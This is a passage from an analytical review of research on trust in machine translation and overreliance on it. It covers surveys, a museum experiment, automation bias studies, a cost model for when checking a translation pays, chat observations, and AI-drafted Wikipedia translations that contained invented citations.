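A satisfied user may also be unaware of errors. About 94% of the UK respondents were native English speakers, and although 60% knew another language well enough to read a menu, few of them could have checked a contract. This limits what the survey can show about bilinguals. A survey by Nurminen and Papula is more relevant because, according to Nunes Vieira and colleagues, many of its 1,579 respondents seemed to be translating from languages they already partly knew.

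Most of the users surveyed by Nunes Vieira and colleagues said that MT was accurate. Yet when they were asked to describe the ideal translation software of the future, the most common theme was quality, and many asked for perfect output. Nunes Vieira's team suggests that people were thinking of undemanding tasks when they rated their own experience, and of an absolute standard when they imagined the future. Someone who calls MT accurate may mean only that it was good enough to follow a friend's holiday post.

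About 77% of users said their use of MT had involved no risk, including a border force officer who used it at work and someone who had used it on a hospital ward to explain medication to a Polish patient. Such uses were rare. Only 19 of the 911 users reported turning to MT when they needed urgent help or were in a serious situation, so a smaller survey might have missed them.

In Lithuania, Kasperė and colleagues also asked what people did with the output. Only 5% said they used it unchanged. Most of the others said they edited it or used it as a source of suggestions for their own translation. These answers may understate reliance on unchecked output, because people may remember a letter they corrected better than web pages they skimmed, and because they can edit a text's style without comparing it with the source.

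Kasperė and colleagues conclude that only people with vocational training use raw MT output to any extent, with 18% of them doing so. Every percentage the study reports for this group's uses of MT is a multiple of one eleventh, which suggests that the group contained 11 people and that the conclusion rests on two of them.

The UK and Lithuanian surveys predate ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about trust in language models that translate. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025) notes that researchers still know little about how the public uses MT, and that few studies involve ordinary users.

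### Age, education and language skill

Later papers have misreported the Lithuanian survey's finding on age. Tosun cites the survey as showing that older and less educated people were more likely to find MT reliable and satisfactory, and so do Kasperė and colleagues in their eye-tracking paper. The survey found a small negative correlation between age and satisfaction (−0.17, p = 0.001). Higher scores must mean greater satisfaction, because the average of 3.4 out of 5 would not otherwise fit the published answers, so older users were slightly less satisfied. Age accounted for about 3% of the variation in satisfaction ranks.

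Education had no detectable relationship with satisfaction (−0.01, p = 0.79), so it can't be counted as a predictor on this evidence, but Kasperė and colleagues state in their abstract and conclusions that dissatisfaction increases with education. About 45% of people with a higher education were satisfied or very satisfied, compared with 46% of those with a secondary education. The share was 62% among people who had not finished secondary school, but there seem to have been only 13 of them.

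The age result from the Lithuanian survey also does not carry over to Tosun's sample. The survey excluded anyone under 18, while many of Tosun's early bilinguals were teenagers, and it measured satisfaction with MT, while she measured preference for it. Her late bilinguals were older than the early ones and preferred MT more in three settings, but because of these differences, that does not necessarily contradict the Lithuanian pattern.

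Language skill is more consistently related to attitudes. In Rossetti and colleagues' study, people with weaker English trusted the unedited crisis messages more, and professional translators were less satisfied than ordinary readers with the Lithuanian recipe. In García's 2010 survey of the translation industry, which Kasperė and colleagues review, fewer than 5% of professional translators rated MT quality very high. Clients who knew about MT and requested it rated it intermediate or positive.

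Skilled readers may trust the software less because they notice more errors. Professionals also have other reasons to be critical. Research reviewed by Tosun found that some translators see MT as a threat to their industry, and that they resist it less when they help develop and introduce it. García's respondents were also judging much weaker systems. Rossetti and colleagues' result is harder to explain by professional interest, but their study was small.

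Tosun's late bilinguals knew Turkish better than the early bilinguals and detected more of the firsthand errors, but they did not trust MT noticeably less. The link between skill and distrust may appear only when the difference in skill is larger, such as between a translator and someone with basic English. People may also judge MT by the errors they usually encounter. A bilingual who spots a missing "apparently" in an experiment may never have noticed one in a real translation.

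Surveys give mixed results on whether people with more experience of MT view it more favourably. The 119 frequent users surveyed by Robertson and colleagues tended to criticise its quality, while the UK users, who included occasional ones, were mostly happy with it. Nunes Vieira and colleagues think this difference probably reflects what people used MT for. In Tosun's regressions, frequent users preferred MT more in daily settings and less in legal ones.

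### Stakes and convenience

People say they are more cautious about MT when mistakes would matter. Orrego-Carmona (2022), in *Machine translation in everyone's hands*, analysed answers from 17 regular users, mostly professionals with a background in languages. They were happy to use MT for emails, internal reports and foreign news, but thought a person should be involved when a text would have many readers or stay in use for a long time. Some UK respondents made a similar distinction, including one who would hire a professional for legal, business or study purposes.

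These statements describe hypothetical or remembered choices. The 17 users were also answering a question from a translation journal, so they had probably thought about MT more than most people. Even they made exceptions; for example, one followed the war in Ukraine through the translation tools built into Twitter and YouTube, where a mistranslation could be quite misleading.

An online experiment with 284 participants provides better evidence that people hold MT to a different standard. In *Human evaluations of machine translation in an ethically charged situation*, Asscher and Glikson showed people identical translations and attributed them to either a human or a machine. Nunes Vieira and colleagues report that participants rated the translations more favourably when they believed a human had produced them. According to Tosun, both translators and non-translators were biased against MT.

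People who rate machine translation below human translation may still choose to use it. For example, a defendant's sister might use it because no interpreter is available until Thursday. This could be one reason why late bilinguals gave machine translation their highest preference rating in legal settings. Another possible reason is that "legal" covers anything from a parking fine to a murder trial, and participants had to decide for themselves which to imagine.

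Convenience is the most consistent reason people give for choosing MT. Tosun's participants mentioned it, as did some of Orrego-Carmona's users, who found MT quicker than a dictionary. In the UK, Nunes Vieira and colleagues asked what would make people prefer MT to professional human translators. Usability was the most common theme in the answers, often together with speed and cost. About 77% of users said they had chosen MT because it served their purpose well, and 23% said they had used it for lack of a better alternative.

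Some UK respondents gave more personal reasons, saying that asking a machine was less embarrassing than asking a person, or that MT gave them privacy. MT may not be private, since users of an online service send their text to a company. But the belief could still matter a good deal in a clinic, where a patient might otherwise have to describe her symptoms through her teenage son. She could prefer MT even if she knew that her son would translate better.

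Several studies offer some evidence that convenience, language skill and the stakes are related to preference for machine translation, although Tosun's preference ratings do not follow the stakes. Age is weakly related to satisfaction in one survey, and trust predicts preference in opposite directions within a single sample. Only Tosun's regressions include age of acquisition and detection scores as predictors. None of the larger surveys measured either one, so the only evidence that they affect preference comes from 36 women and a statistical model whose predictions for two of them can differ by more than 100 points on a 100-point scale.

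## Acting on faulty translations, and when that is overreliance

Questionnaires show what people say they would do with MT. To observe their actual behavior, researchers have to give them decisions to make based on translations, some of which are wrong.

Overreliance means acting on output that is wrong, or leaving output unchecked when checking would have been worth the effort. People can do one without the other. A tourist who follows a mistranslated sign acts on wrong output, though he may have had no way of knowing. If a nurse hands over an unchecked leaflet that happens to be correct, she does no harm, but she takes a risk that a two-minute check would have reduced. Experiments usually count bad decisions, so their results give little evidence of whether a check would have been worthwhile.

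### An earlier survey on trust

Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, asked how errors change people's trust in MT. They showed 89 people in the United States five machine-translated news passages in sequence. Participants rated their trust in each translation and in the system, then saw a human translation and could revise their ratings. Only the fourth passage differed between groups. One group saw a clumsy translation, another saw a fluent one with the wrong meaning, and a control group saw a good one.

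In Martindale and Carpuat's study, the clumsy passage reduced average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, but trust recovered as soon as people saw another good translation. The fluent mistranslation reduced trust by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the control group. Seeing the human version made no significant difference to how much people trusted the mistranslation. Martindale and Carpuat had expected the fluent mistranslation to reduce trust the most, because people are more likely to accept fluent wording, and in an earlier experiment on face recognition, people lost more trust in a system after accepting a wrong suggestion than after rejecting one.

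Martindale and Carpuat checked that participants had understood the machine translation but not that they had understood the human one, so some may not have realised that the two versions disagreed. They also used only one passage for each type of error. Half of the participants who had understood all the other passages misunderstood the clumsily worded one, so people may have been reacting to confusion as much as to bad style. Participants never had to use the translations, so the survey measured trust and not reliance.

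### The museum experiment

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also asked participants to make a decision. The team recruited visitors at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., and analysed the answers of 452 people. Of these, 63 said they knew no Spanish, 353 said they knew some and 36 said they were highly proficient.

Participants helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. In each of four rounds, they saw a short Spanish message with an English translation. They rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures matched the Spanish message, and rated their confidence in the choice. The researchers then told them whether they had chosen correctly. The translations were accurate in the first and last rounds and contained errors in the middle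 two.

Xiao and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to see one of three kinds of error. A harmful adequacy error made the English fit the wrong picture, but with the other two kinds, the correct picture was still the better match.

| Kind of error | Spanish message | Meaning | Translation shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency error | *Toqué los parlantes blancos que colgaban del árbol* | I touched the white loudspeakers that hung from the tree | I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol |
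| Harmless adequacy error | *Subí al tercer piso* | I went up to the third floor | Take it to the third floor |
| Harmful adequacy error | *Vi una historia cobrar vida* | I saw a story come to life | I saw history come to life |

In the last example, the correct picture showed an illuminated open book and the wrong one showed a screen with a historical speech. The English sentence sounds natural, so only someone who looks at *una historia* could notice that it should be translated as "a story".

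The same mistranslation could be harmless or harmful depending on the pictures. The message *Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas* means "I stepped on letters and signs of many languages", but the translation began with "Write". This error was harmful when the alternative to the picture of the decorated floor showed a wall of sticky notes that visitors had filled in, but harmless when it showed a girl looking at a newspaper on a screen.

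The main results differed by knowledge of Spanish. In the table, a group "noticed" a kind of error if it rated translations with that error significantly lower than accurate ones.

| | No Spanish | Some Spanish | High proficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 63 | 353 | 36 |
| Noticed fluency errors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Noticed adequacy errors | No | No | Yes |
| Chose worse when the error was harmful | Yes | Yes | No |

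When a translation contained a harmful error, the odds of choosing the right picture were about nine times lower than with an accurate translation (model coefficient −2.18). Someone who would otherwise choose correctly 90% of the time would do so about half the time, although the size of the drop depended on how much Spanish the person knew.

People with better Spanish were somewhat more confident in their choices. The type of error had no significant effect on confidence, so participants misled by a translation seem to have been about as confident as those who had read an accurate one.

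At the end, participants reported whether they had evaluated the translations by comparing the Spanish with the English, by using their own knowledge of Spanish, or with no particular strategy. Highly proficient people overwhelmingly reported using their own knowledge. Participants who had seen harmful errors were more likely to report comparing the texts, probably because they had just learned that they had chosen the wrong picture. People who knew little Spanish still made worse decisions even when they compared the texts.

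Participants also rated their willingness to use the tool again on a five-point scale. The averages were 2.81 after fluency errors, 2.90 after harmful adequacy errors and 3.00 after harmless ones. The first two were significantly lower than the third, but the differences were small, and each average had a standard error of about 0.20. Xiao and colleagues conclude that experiencing the impact of errors prompted people to reconsider using MT in future. However, they had no group that saw only accurate translations, so the ratings can be used to compare types of error but not to measure how much errors in general reduced willingness to use the tool.

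The order of the three averages still suggests that an error reduced willingness if it was visible in the English or if the researchers' feedback exposed it. Hardly anyone receives that feedback outside an experiment. A user whose translation says "history" instead of "story" may go to the wrong exhibit and conclude that her friend gave bad directions.

### How far the museum results apply to bilinguals

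The highly proficient participants most resemble the bilinguals whom people rely on to check translations. They noticed every kind of error, and their decisions did not detectably suffer. But these 36 people were divided among three kinds of error, so each condition had about 12 people, who each saw two faulty translations. With about 24 decisions per condition, a fall from 95% to 80% correct would probably not have been statistically significant. The finding that these participants noticed the errors is more secure, because the difference in ratings must have been large to reach significance in such a small group.

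They also did not need the translation. The task was to match a picture with the Spanish message, which someone who reads Spanish well can do without looking at the English. Their choices therefore show that they understood Spanish. By contrast, a bilingual who uses MT to avoid reading a long Spanish document would be relying on the English.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains a common difficulty in research on reliance: researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's own initial decision agrees with the advice. Researchers usually address this by asking people to decide first, then showing them the advice to see whether they change their minds. In the museum, participants saw both texts at once, so a correct choice after an accurate translation could have come from either text.

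The 353 people with some Spanish were a much larger group, and their results are less encouraging. They could tell that "the aol" was wrong, but they did not rate fluent mistranslations significantly lower than accurate translations, and harmful errors misled them. "Some Spanish" could mean anything from a few words to comfortable conversation. Many of the relatives and colleagues who are asked to check a translation would probably put themselves in this category.

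Surprisingly, people with no Spanish did not give lower ratings even to translations with fluency errors, although native English speakers had detected these errors when the researchers tested their materials. The participants with no Spanish may have taken the question literally. Someone who can't read the Spanish could fairly answer "unclear" for every translation, which would look like failing to notice errors. This group was also small, with about 21 people per condition.

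Some of the materials are also debatable. The harmless adequacy errors included "I listened to the babbles of a little baby" for *Escuché los balbuceos de una pequeña bebé*. The English omits only that the baby is a girl, so accepting it is hardly a mistake. The fluency errors included "I wrote my thoughts on the sticky book" for a message about a sticky note, which changes the meaning as well as sounding odd. These errors differed from the others largely in how glaring they were.

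Museum visitors who volunteer for a language experiment may read more carefully than most MT users, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also asked participants to rate each translation before making a decision, which prompted everyone to evaluate it. But the worst possible outcome was failing to find a fictional person's belongings, so participants had little reason to make an effort. It is hard to say which of these influences was stronger.

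### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists have studied for decades how people also act on wrong output from autopilots, alarms and diagnostic software. Complacency means monitoring a system too little, typically because it has been reliable. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice and disregard information that contradicts it. It leads to commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system did not alert them to it. A bilingual who sends a mistranslated sentence makes a commission error. Failing to notice that the software left out a paragraph is closer to an omission error.

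Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews research on complacency and automation bias and argues that attention plays a central part in both. Complacency occurs when other tasks compete for attention. Both affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. If translation works the same way, knowing two languages well is not enough to keep someone from missing translation errors while busy with another task.

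Later research only partly supports the emphasis on competing tasks. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a review by Lyell and Coiera found that mental load worsens automation bias, but that the bias also occurs when people have only one task. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors, neither interruptions nor harder tasks affected the number of errors due to automation bias. Correct warnings greatly reduced prescribing errors, so participants would have done worse by ignoring the software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

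An experiment with radiologists gives a sense of how much expertise helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
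|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others, but their accuracy still fell by 37 percentage points. Bilinguals might be better at resisting wrong translations, because reading a short text in a language one knows may involve less doubt than reading a mammogram. But radiologists have to look at the image to do their job, while someone with a finished translation can skip the source.

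*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites evidence that automation bias is stronger in ambiguous or uncommon cases, under time pressure, and when an interface encourages people to accept its output by default. Translation apps often meet the last two conditions, because people use them during conversations and the output appears ready to copy, with no prompt to confirm it.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow a system without checking readily available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, they know about the contradictory evidence and follow the system anyway. A bilingual shows weak automation bias if she sends a Spanish translation of her own English email without reading the Spanish. She shows strong automation bias if she reads it, notices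 a wrong date, and sends it anyway because she assumes the software must be right.

Deferring to the translation is easier to understand when the doubtful point is an idiom. A heritage speaker who rates her Turkish at 5 out of 7 might well assume that an unfamiliar phrase is a gap in her own knowledge, and she would often be right. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that the weak form of overreliance resembles negligence, while the strong form interferes with people's duty to use their own judgment in high-stakes decisions. Deferring on a point the user is unsure about seems less objectionable than either, provided she asks someone when it matters.

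### Having no way to check and no alternative

Xiao and colleagues think that participants who knew little or no Spanish followed bad translations because they had no way to evaluate them and did not know what else to do, not because they were confident that the translations were correct. Less proficient participants were less confident and did not benefit from comparing the texts, which fits this explanation.

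This account is plausible for many real situations. A migrant worker with a letter from his landlord and no Spanish-speaking friend can either use the translation or ignore the letter. Carpuat and colleagues point out that access to professional interpreters remains limited in healthcare, and that people also sometimes underuse MT when it could help them.

The experiment cannot really test the explanation, though, because participants had to choose one of two pictures. They could not ask the character what she meant, request a second translation or decline to answer. Those who knew no Spanish had no useful way to check the translation, and no better option than choosing the picture that fit the English, even when the translation was wrong. That choice was right in all four rounds for participants who saw fluency errors or harmless adequacy errors. For those who saw harmful errors, it was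 right in two rounds out of four, which is as good as guessing.

A stronger test would let participants give up a few points to see a second translation or ask a Spanish speaker a question. If they had relied on MT only because they had no alternative, most should take this option when the stakes are high enough. If they still followed the first translation, that would be evidence of misplaced trust or inattention.

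### What the two explanations predict for bilinguals

Bilinguals are a good test case because they can usually check a translation against the source and, if necessary, translate the text themselves. Explaining their reliance by complacency therefore leads to quite different predictions than explaining it by a lack of options.

| Situation | Prediction if complacency is the main cause | Prediction if lack of options is the main cause |
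|---|---|---|
| Bilinguals use MT without a reminder to check | They act on many errors they could have caught | They act on few errors they could have caught |
| They have another urgent task | They act on more errors | Little changes unless they run out of time to check |
| The software has been right for weeks | They check less and miss a larger share of errors | They miss about the same share as before |
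| People who cannot read the source get access to an interpreter | Many continue to use MT unchecked | Most use the interpreter for important texts |

Highly proficient visitors did well, which fits the lack-of-options explanation. But complacency was unlikely in the museum, where the messages were single sentences, the English was wrong half the time, and the researchers asked for an evaluation in every round. A bilingual office worker who has seen 200 good translations in a row has much less reason to check the next one.

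The same person may miss some errors through lack of knowledge and others through inattention. In Tosun's experiment, many early bilinguals seem not to have known the Turkish verb endings well enough to detect errors in them, and telling them to concentrate would not have helped much. But if the same women sent out a translation with the wrong date, lack of knowledge would be a poor explanation. To distinguish the two causes, researchers could record how many errors bilinguals let through in a realistic messaging task, then ask them to check similar translations carefully. Errors they catch only when asked to check would suggest inattention, and errors they miss both times would suggest a lack of knowledge.

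Even inattentive users may have a good reason not to check MT output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations of an AI system's output reduced overreliance when verifying the output was easy compared with doing the task alone. For a bilingual with a short message, verifying is not much easier than translating. She has to read both texts and compare them, which takes nearly as long as writing the translation herself, so MT saves her little time if she checks everything. Whether she is being complacent or sensibly saving effort depends on how serious the consequences of an error would be.

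### When checking is worth its cost

Suppose a bilingual user has a translation of 100 sentences, 10 of which are wrong. She catches 60% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the good sentences.

- She catches 6 errors and misses 4.
- She also rejects 9 of the 90 good sentences.

She therefore objects to 15 sentences and is right about 6 of them, or 40%. Checking removes more than half of the errors, but it takes time, some of which she spends on sentences that were fine.

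To decide whether it was worth it, she needs to compare the harm that checking prevents with what it costs. Let *p* be the error rate, *d* the catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate. Let *L* be the cost of an error that gets through, after subtracting the cost of fixing it, *c* the cost of checking a sentence, and *r* the cost of rejecting a good one. For each sentence, on average, checking prevents *p* × *d* × *L* of harm. It costs *c* for the reading, plus *r* for every good sentence that she rejects, which happens at a rate of (1 − *p*) × *f*. Checking pays when

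*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *r*

Checking a translation is worthwhile only if the error rate times the catch rate times the cost of an error exceeds the cost of checking plus the cost of false rejections.

Minutes are a convenient unit. If she needs 15 seconds to check a sentence and loses two minutes on each one that she rejects, the condition becomes

0.1 × 0.6 × *L* > 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 2

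so *L* must be more than about 7 minutes. Fixing an error also takes two minutes, so checking pays if the average error would otherwise do more than about 9 minutes' worth of harm.

This threshold rises as software improves. If only one sentence in 100 is wrong and everything else stays the same, an error has to do about 77 minutes' worth of harm before checking is worthwhile. Only about 6% of the user's objections would then be right. People who stop checking ordinary texts as MT gets better may therefore be making the right decision, even if they look complacent. But they risk carrying the habit over to texts in which an error would do far more harm.

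The best way to check also depends on the stakes. Two people can have the same detection score but differ in how readily they reject sentences. For example, one might catch 32% of errors without rejecting any good sentences, while the other catches every error but rejects 68% of the good sentences. If there are 10 errors in 100 sentences and each rejection takes two minutes, the two checkers are equally useful when a missed error wastes 20 minutes. The lenient checker is better if a missed error wastes less time than that, while the suspicious one is better if it wastes more, and far better if it wastes ten hours.

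### Chats and clinics

Preferring MT despite known errors can be reasonable in one setting and unreasonable in another. The table compares three ways to translate the 100 sentences, with time, fees and harm from errors all converted to minutes. An average error counts as 1 minute in a chat between friends and 600 minutes in written instructions for a patient. A professional translator's fees and the wait count as 300 minutes, and one error remains. All of these figures are invented, and converting harm to a patient into minutes is crude, but the contrast between the two settings would remain even if the figures changed quite a lot.

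| | Chat | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| MT without checking | 10 | 6,000 |
| MT checked by the bilingual user | 59 | 2,455 |
| Professional translation | 301 | 900 |

In the chat, unchecked MT is easily the best choice, even for someone who knows that one sentence in ten is wrong. Her friend can ask what she meant, which will quickly clear up most misunderstandings. Checking every message would take nearly an hour and save six minutes of confusion.

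In the clinic, unchecked MT is by far the worst choice. A patient sent home with the wrong dose may not discover the error until it has done harm. Checking saves much more than it costs, but the four remaining errors still cost more than a professional translation would. A bilingual colleague's check makes the text safer but not safe enough, and it may discourage the clinic from paying for a better translation.

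The professional is the better option only if one is available. In this example, checked MT becomes preferable once the extra delay would do more than about 26 hours' worth of harm, which is possible if a patient needs to start treatment immediately. A similar calculation could justify preferring MT in a legal setting, if the alternative is signing something unread. Tosun's late bilinguals gave MT their highest rating in that setting. Refusing a usable translation can also be a mistake, and *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review which found that people underrely on AI more often than they overrely on it.

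Averages don't show how much the harm from errors varies, even within a single document. In a discharge leaflet, a clumsy greeting does no damage, while a missing "not" could put someone back in hospital. Users can therefore check selectively. If five of the 100 sentences contain doses, dates or warnings, reading those five against the source takes just over a minute and may prevent most of the harm. To recognise which sentences matter, users need to know enough of the source language or the subject. They will still miss anything dangerous that the software has introduced into a sentence that looked harmless.

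Users rarely know any of these quantities accurately. They can estimate how long a check takes, but they seldom find out how many errors they missed, and unnoticed adequacy errors make the software seem better than it is. A user who has never had a complaint may conclude that the error rate is close to zero. Martindale and Carpuat counted 434 misleading translations among 43,911 passages from a 2016 comparison of systems, or about 1%. At that rate, someone who translates 20 such passages a day would get a misleading one about every five days.

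The person who decides whether to check a translation is also often not the person an error would harm. A sender who skips the check saves herself time, but the recipient may take the wrong tablet or miss the appointment. Skipping it can be rational for her if she considers only the effects on herself, and still be overreliance once the effects on everyone are counted. The harm an error can do may also change after someone has written the text. Martindale and Carpuat recount that in 2017 Israeli police mistakenly arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook had mistranslated "good morning" as "attack them". A mistranslated greeting would normally matter little, but the police were using the translation to decide whether to arrest someone, and any Arabic speaker could have corrected it in seconds.

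## Checking of machine translation in public services, hospitals and Wikipedia

The museum visitors knew that a researcher wanted their opinion of each translation. People who use MT to get a ceiling repaired or apply for asylum are usually focused on that task, and nobody has told them to look for errors. Observations and case reports give a better idea of how people check translations in these conditions, but they are poor evidence of how often checking fails.

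### Chats about housing and jobs

Robertson and Díaz (2022), in *Understanding and Being Understood*, observed 19 pairs of people chatting through Google Translate. Each pair acted out one of three situations: a tenant asking a landlord for repairs, a cleaner discussing workplace safety with a client, or a parent interviewing a nanny. The landlord, client or parent wrote in English. The tenant, cleaner or nanny wrote in Spanish, Farsi, Tagalog or Igbo, and was bilingual in that language and English. The pairs had to settle a disagreement and agree on a time to meet. Ten of the 19 did both, in chats that lasted a median of 22 minutes.

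Participants saw their own messages as written and their partner's messages only in translation. They marked anything confusing with an emoji that their partner could not see. Afterwards, a researcher interviewed each person about the whole chat, showing the original messages beside the translations, and asked the bilingual participants to correct the translations. The interviews could therefore reveal errors that nobody had noticed during the chat.

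Of the 628 messages, 236 (38%) caused some misunderstanding or needed correcting. This count includes messages that caused no trouble but that a bilingual participant corrected afterwards. Robertson and Díaz say it was rare for someone to wrongly believe they had understood, but several participants learned of such a case only in the interview.

People judged the translations mainly by whether they read well and whether the conversation made sense. One English speaker was sure he had understood "like a hundred percent of the time". In another pair, the Igbo speaker found the chat smooth, while his partner said she would have been very frustrated if it had been real. Neither could tell from their own side how well the software was translating in the other direction.

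The table shows four messages that went wrong.

| What the sender meant | What arrived | How the recipient took it |
|---|---|---|
| One of my children has a cashew allergy | An Igbo message that seemed to describe a stubborn child | The child is difficult |
| Have a good time (from Igbo) | "I have a night time" | He can work nights |
| Okay (*Sige po*, from Tagalog) | The same words, untranslated | Possibly slang from another generation |
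| When can you get someone to fix this ceiling? (from Igbo) | "Please hurry up and get someone to fix the ceiling" | A surprisingly pushy tenant |

The allergy message could have done the most harm. The parent had also asked whether the nanny had experience with allergies and training with an EpiPen, which injects adrenaline in an emergency. The nanny replied in Igbo that he could handle them. This answer made sense for either stubborn children or allergies, so the parent took it as confirmation and moved on. At the start of his interview, the man playing the nanny said he had understood everything, but he realised he had not when he saw the original message.

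A more specific question, such as what the nanny would do if the child ate a cashew, might have exposed the mistake. An answer about patience and firm rules would have revealed the misunderstanding. Asking "Do you understand?" would have been useless, because both the parent and the nanny thought they did.

He also knew English well and could have read the parent's original message, but the interface hid it. It also hid the English versions of his own messages, so he couldn't check them before they went out. Knowing both languages was little use as a safeguard in these chats because participants could see only one version of each message. Many apps show both versions, but users still have to look at them.

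Robertson and Díaz point out that people rarely use MT between two languages they know well, and that participants in a role play may accept a vaguer understanding than they would in real life. A real parent, for example, would probably make more effort over an allergy. Bilingual participants could sometimes understand a literally translated idiom by translating it back in their heads, which a monolingual nanny could not do. The chats took place in 2021, when there was very little training data for translation software, particularly for Igbo, so the share of faulty messages is likely to be lower today.

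### Responses to confusing messages

Even when participants noticed something wrong, they seldom asked about it. Robertson and Díaz counted 60 messages in which the recipient ignored the confusing part, 21 in which the recipient guessed, and 20 requests for clarification. These counts are rough because they depend partly on what participants remembered to mention in the interview.

Readers sometimes guessed the meaning of a faulty translation correctly. When a nanny had no training in CPR (resuscitation), her translated message seemed to say that the parent could take a class if the parent paid for it. The parent correctly guessed that "you" should have been "I". The Korean pupils in Yoon and Chon's study had to make almost the same correction, from "you" to "he". But "I have a night time" was equally odd, and the reader wrongly guessed that the sender could work nights. He had thought about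 the message because of its clumsy wording, but he had not asked what it meant.

People often kept the conversation going with replies that would fit almost any message. One participant, puzzled by a message that seemed to be about roofs and Sundays, asked when they could start. The sender of a confusing message tends to take any relevant reply as evidence that the other person understood it. Two people playing landlords knew that their tenant had a leak but struggled to find out how serious it was.

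Participants also had trouble deciding whether to blame the software or the other person. They easily recognised untranslated words as a software fault, but errors of tone were harder to identify, and people described their partners' messages as "abrupt", "rude" and "flirtatious". In one chat, the software garbled an ordinary request for clarification so badly that the Igbo speaker thought his partner was tired of talking to him. This could discourage people from asking again. Robertson and Díaz cite an earlier experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which people blamed their partner less for errors when they believed MT was in use. A visible reminder that the text is a translation might therefore help a little.

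Participants who tried to prevent errors by using simple language had mixed success. One man wanted to ask politely whether the cleaner could clean the building. He reworded the request several times to get it across, and each version was easier to translate but sounded more like an order, until he was writing "I want this building cleaned by tomorrow". Others tried to avoid idioms but used them without noticing.

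### Translators of Wikipedia articles

The non-profit Open Knowledge Association (OKA) pays translators to check machine translations of Wikipedia articles. They choose an article, translate it with a language model such as Claude or ChatGPT, review the result and publish it under their own accounts. OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, reports in *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026) that about 80 translators have published 10,000 articles in three years.

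In late 2025, OKA compared the AI drafts of 119 articles in ten language pairs with the versions its translators published. According to Zimmermann, the translators changed 27% of the AI text. About 74% of their corrections fixed problems the AI had introduced, and the other 26% fixed weaknesses in the original article. Between 5% and 6% of the errors altered the meaning. He concludes that nobody should publish this output without review.

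Zimmermann doesn't give the number of corrections, so it is unclear how many meaning errors a typical article contained. If an article needed 100 corrections, 74 would have been for problems introduced by the AI, and about four would have involved a change of meaning. A translator would have to find those four among dozens of awkward phrases and broken links.

The comparison also leaves out every error that the translators missed, because those errors appear in both the draft and the published article. This probably makes meaning errors look rarer than they are, since they are harder to find than clumsy wording. Suppose that translators found 90% of the harmless errors but only half of those that altered the meaning. If 5.5% of the errors they corrected had altered the meaning, the true share in the drafts would be about 9.5%. These detection rates are invented, and to measure the real ones,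 OKA would need a second group of bilinguals to check the published articles against the originals.

Thorough checking took a long time. The evaluation covered 1,068 hours of work, or about nine hours per article. This includes choosing links and repairing formatting, but Zimmermann writes that verification is still the slowest step. An OKA advertisement for a job paying $397 a month, quoted in 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, expected translators to publish 5 to 20 articles in a week of up to 40 hours, depending on length. This allows two to eight hours per article.

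The advertisement seems to be several years old, since it mentions only 1,500 published articles, and those articles may have been shorter. Zimmermann told 404 Media that OKA pays by the hour and sets no fixed quota. He said some translators whose work caused problems had produced unusually large amounts for the time they spent, which he attributes to enthusiasm rather than pressure.

OKA's *Instructions for editors* may also lead translators to expect few errors. They tell recruits, who are usually new to editing Wikipedia, that language models correctly translate more than 90% of the text. That could be compatible with changing 27% of it, since many changes concern style or formatting. The instructions also require translators to proofread the whole article, and warn that models occasionally invent content and that Gemini often summarises or omits material. A translator who read only the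 English would have no reason to suspect that a paragraph was missing.

Some of these translators may be working between two languages that are both foreign to them. Zimmermann's example of a multilingual contributor is someone in Latin America who translates a French article into English. If Spanish is her first language, she needs to know French well enough to find changes of meaning and English well enough to recognise awkward sentences. Research on bilinguals who grew up with one of the two languages does not show how well she would do either task.

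### Invented content and the 2026 restrictions

Wikipedia editors found serious problems in some OKA translations. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family, French nobles, cited a page of a book for the family's origins. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, looked up the page and found nothing about the family. In an article on the 1879 French Senate election, some paragraphs cited sources unrelated to their claims. Other translations swapped sources or added unsourced sentences.

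According to a Wikipedia page on the dispute, quoted by 404 Media, many of the translators had very poor English and "don't read through their work (or are incapable of seeing problems)". Editors usually can't tell from a published article whether inattention or a lack of knowledge is to blame for its errors.

The editors allowed OKA's work to continue but set a penalty for OKA translators who repeatedly add content that the cited source does not support. A translator who receives four justified warnings for this within six months will be blocked without further warning if another example is found. Editors may then delete what that translator added unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it.

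Zimmermann accepts that some articles contained fabricated citations and that some translators clearly had not read their own output. But he says the most serious case involved a translator adding material that was not in the original article, rather than a mistranslation. The translator cited a page unrelated to the subject, and the AI draft made this bad decision easier to miss. He therefore thinks the main risk arises when translators act as editors by adding content or filling gaps.

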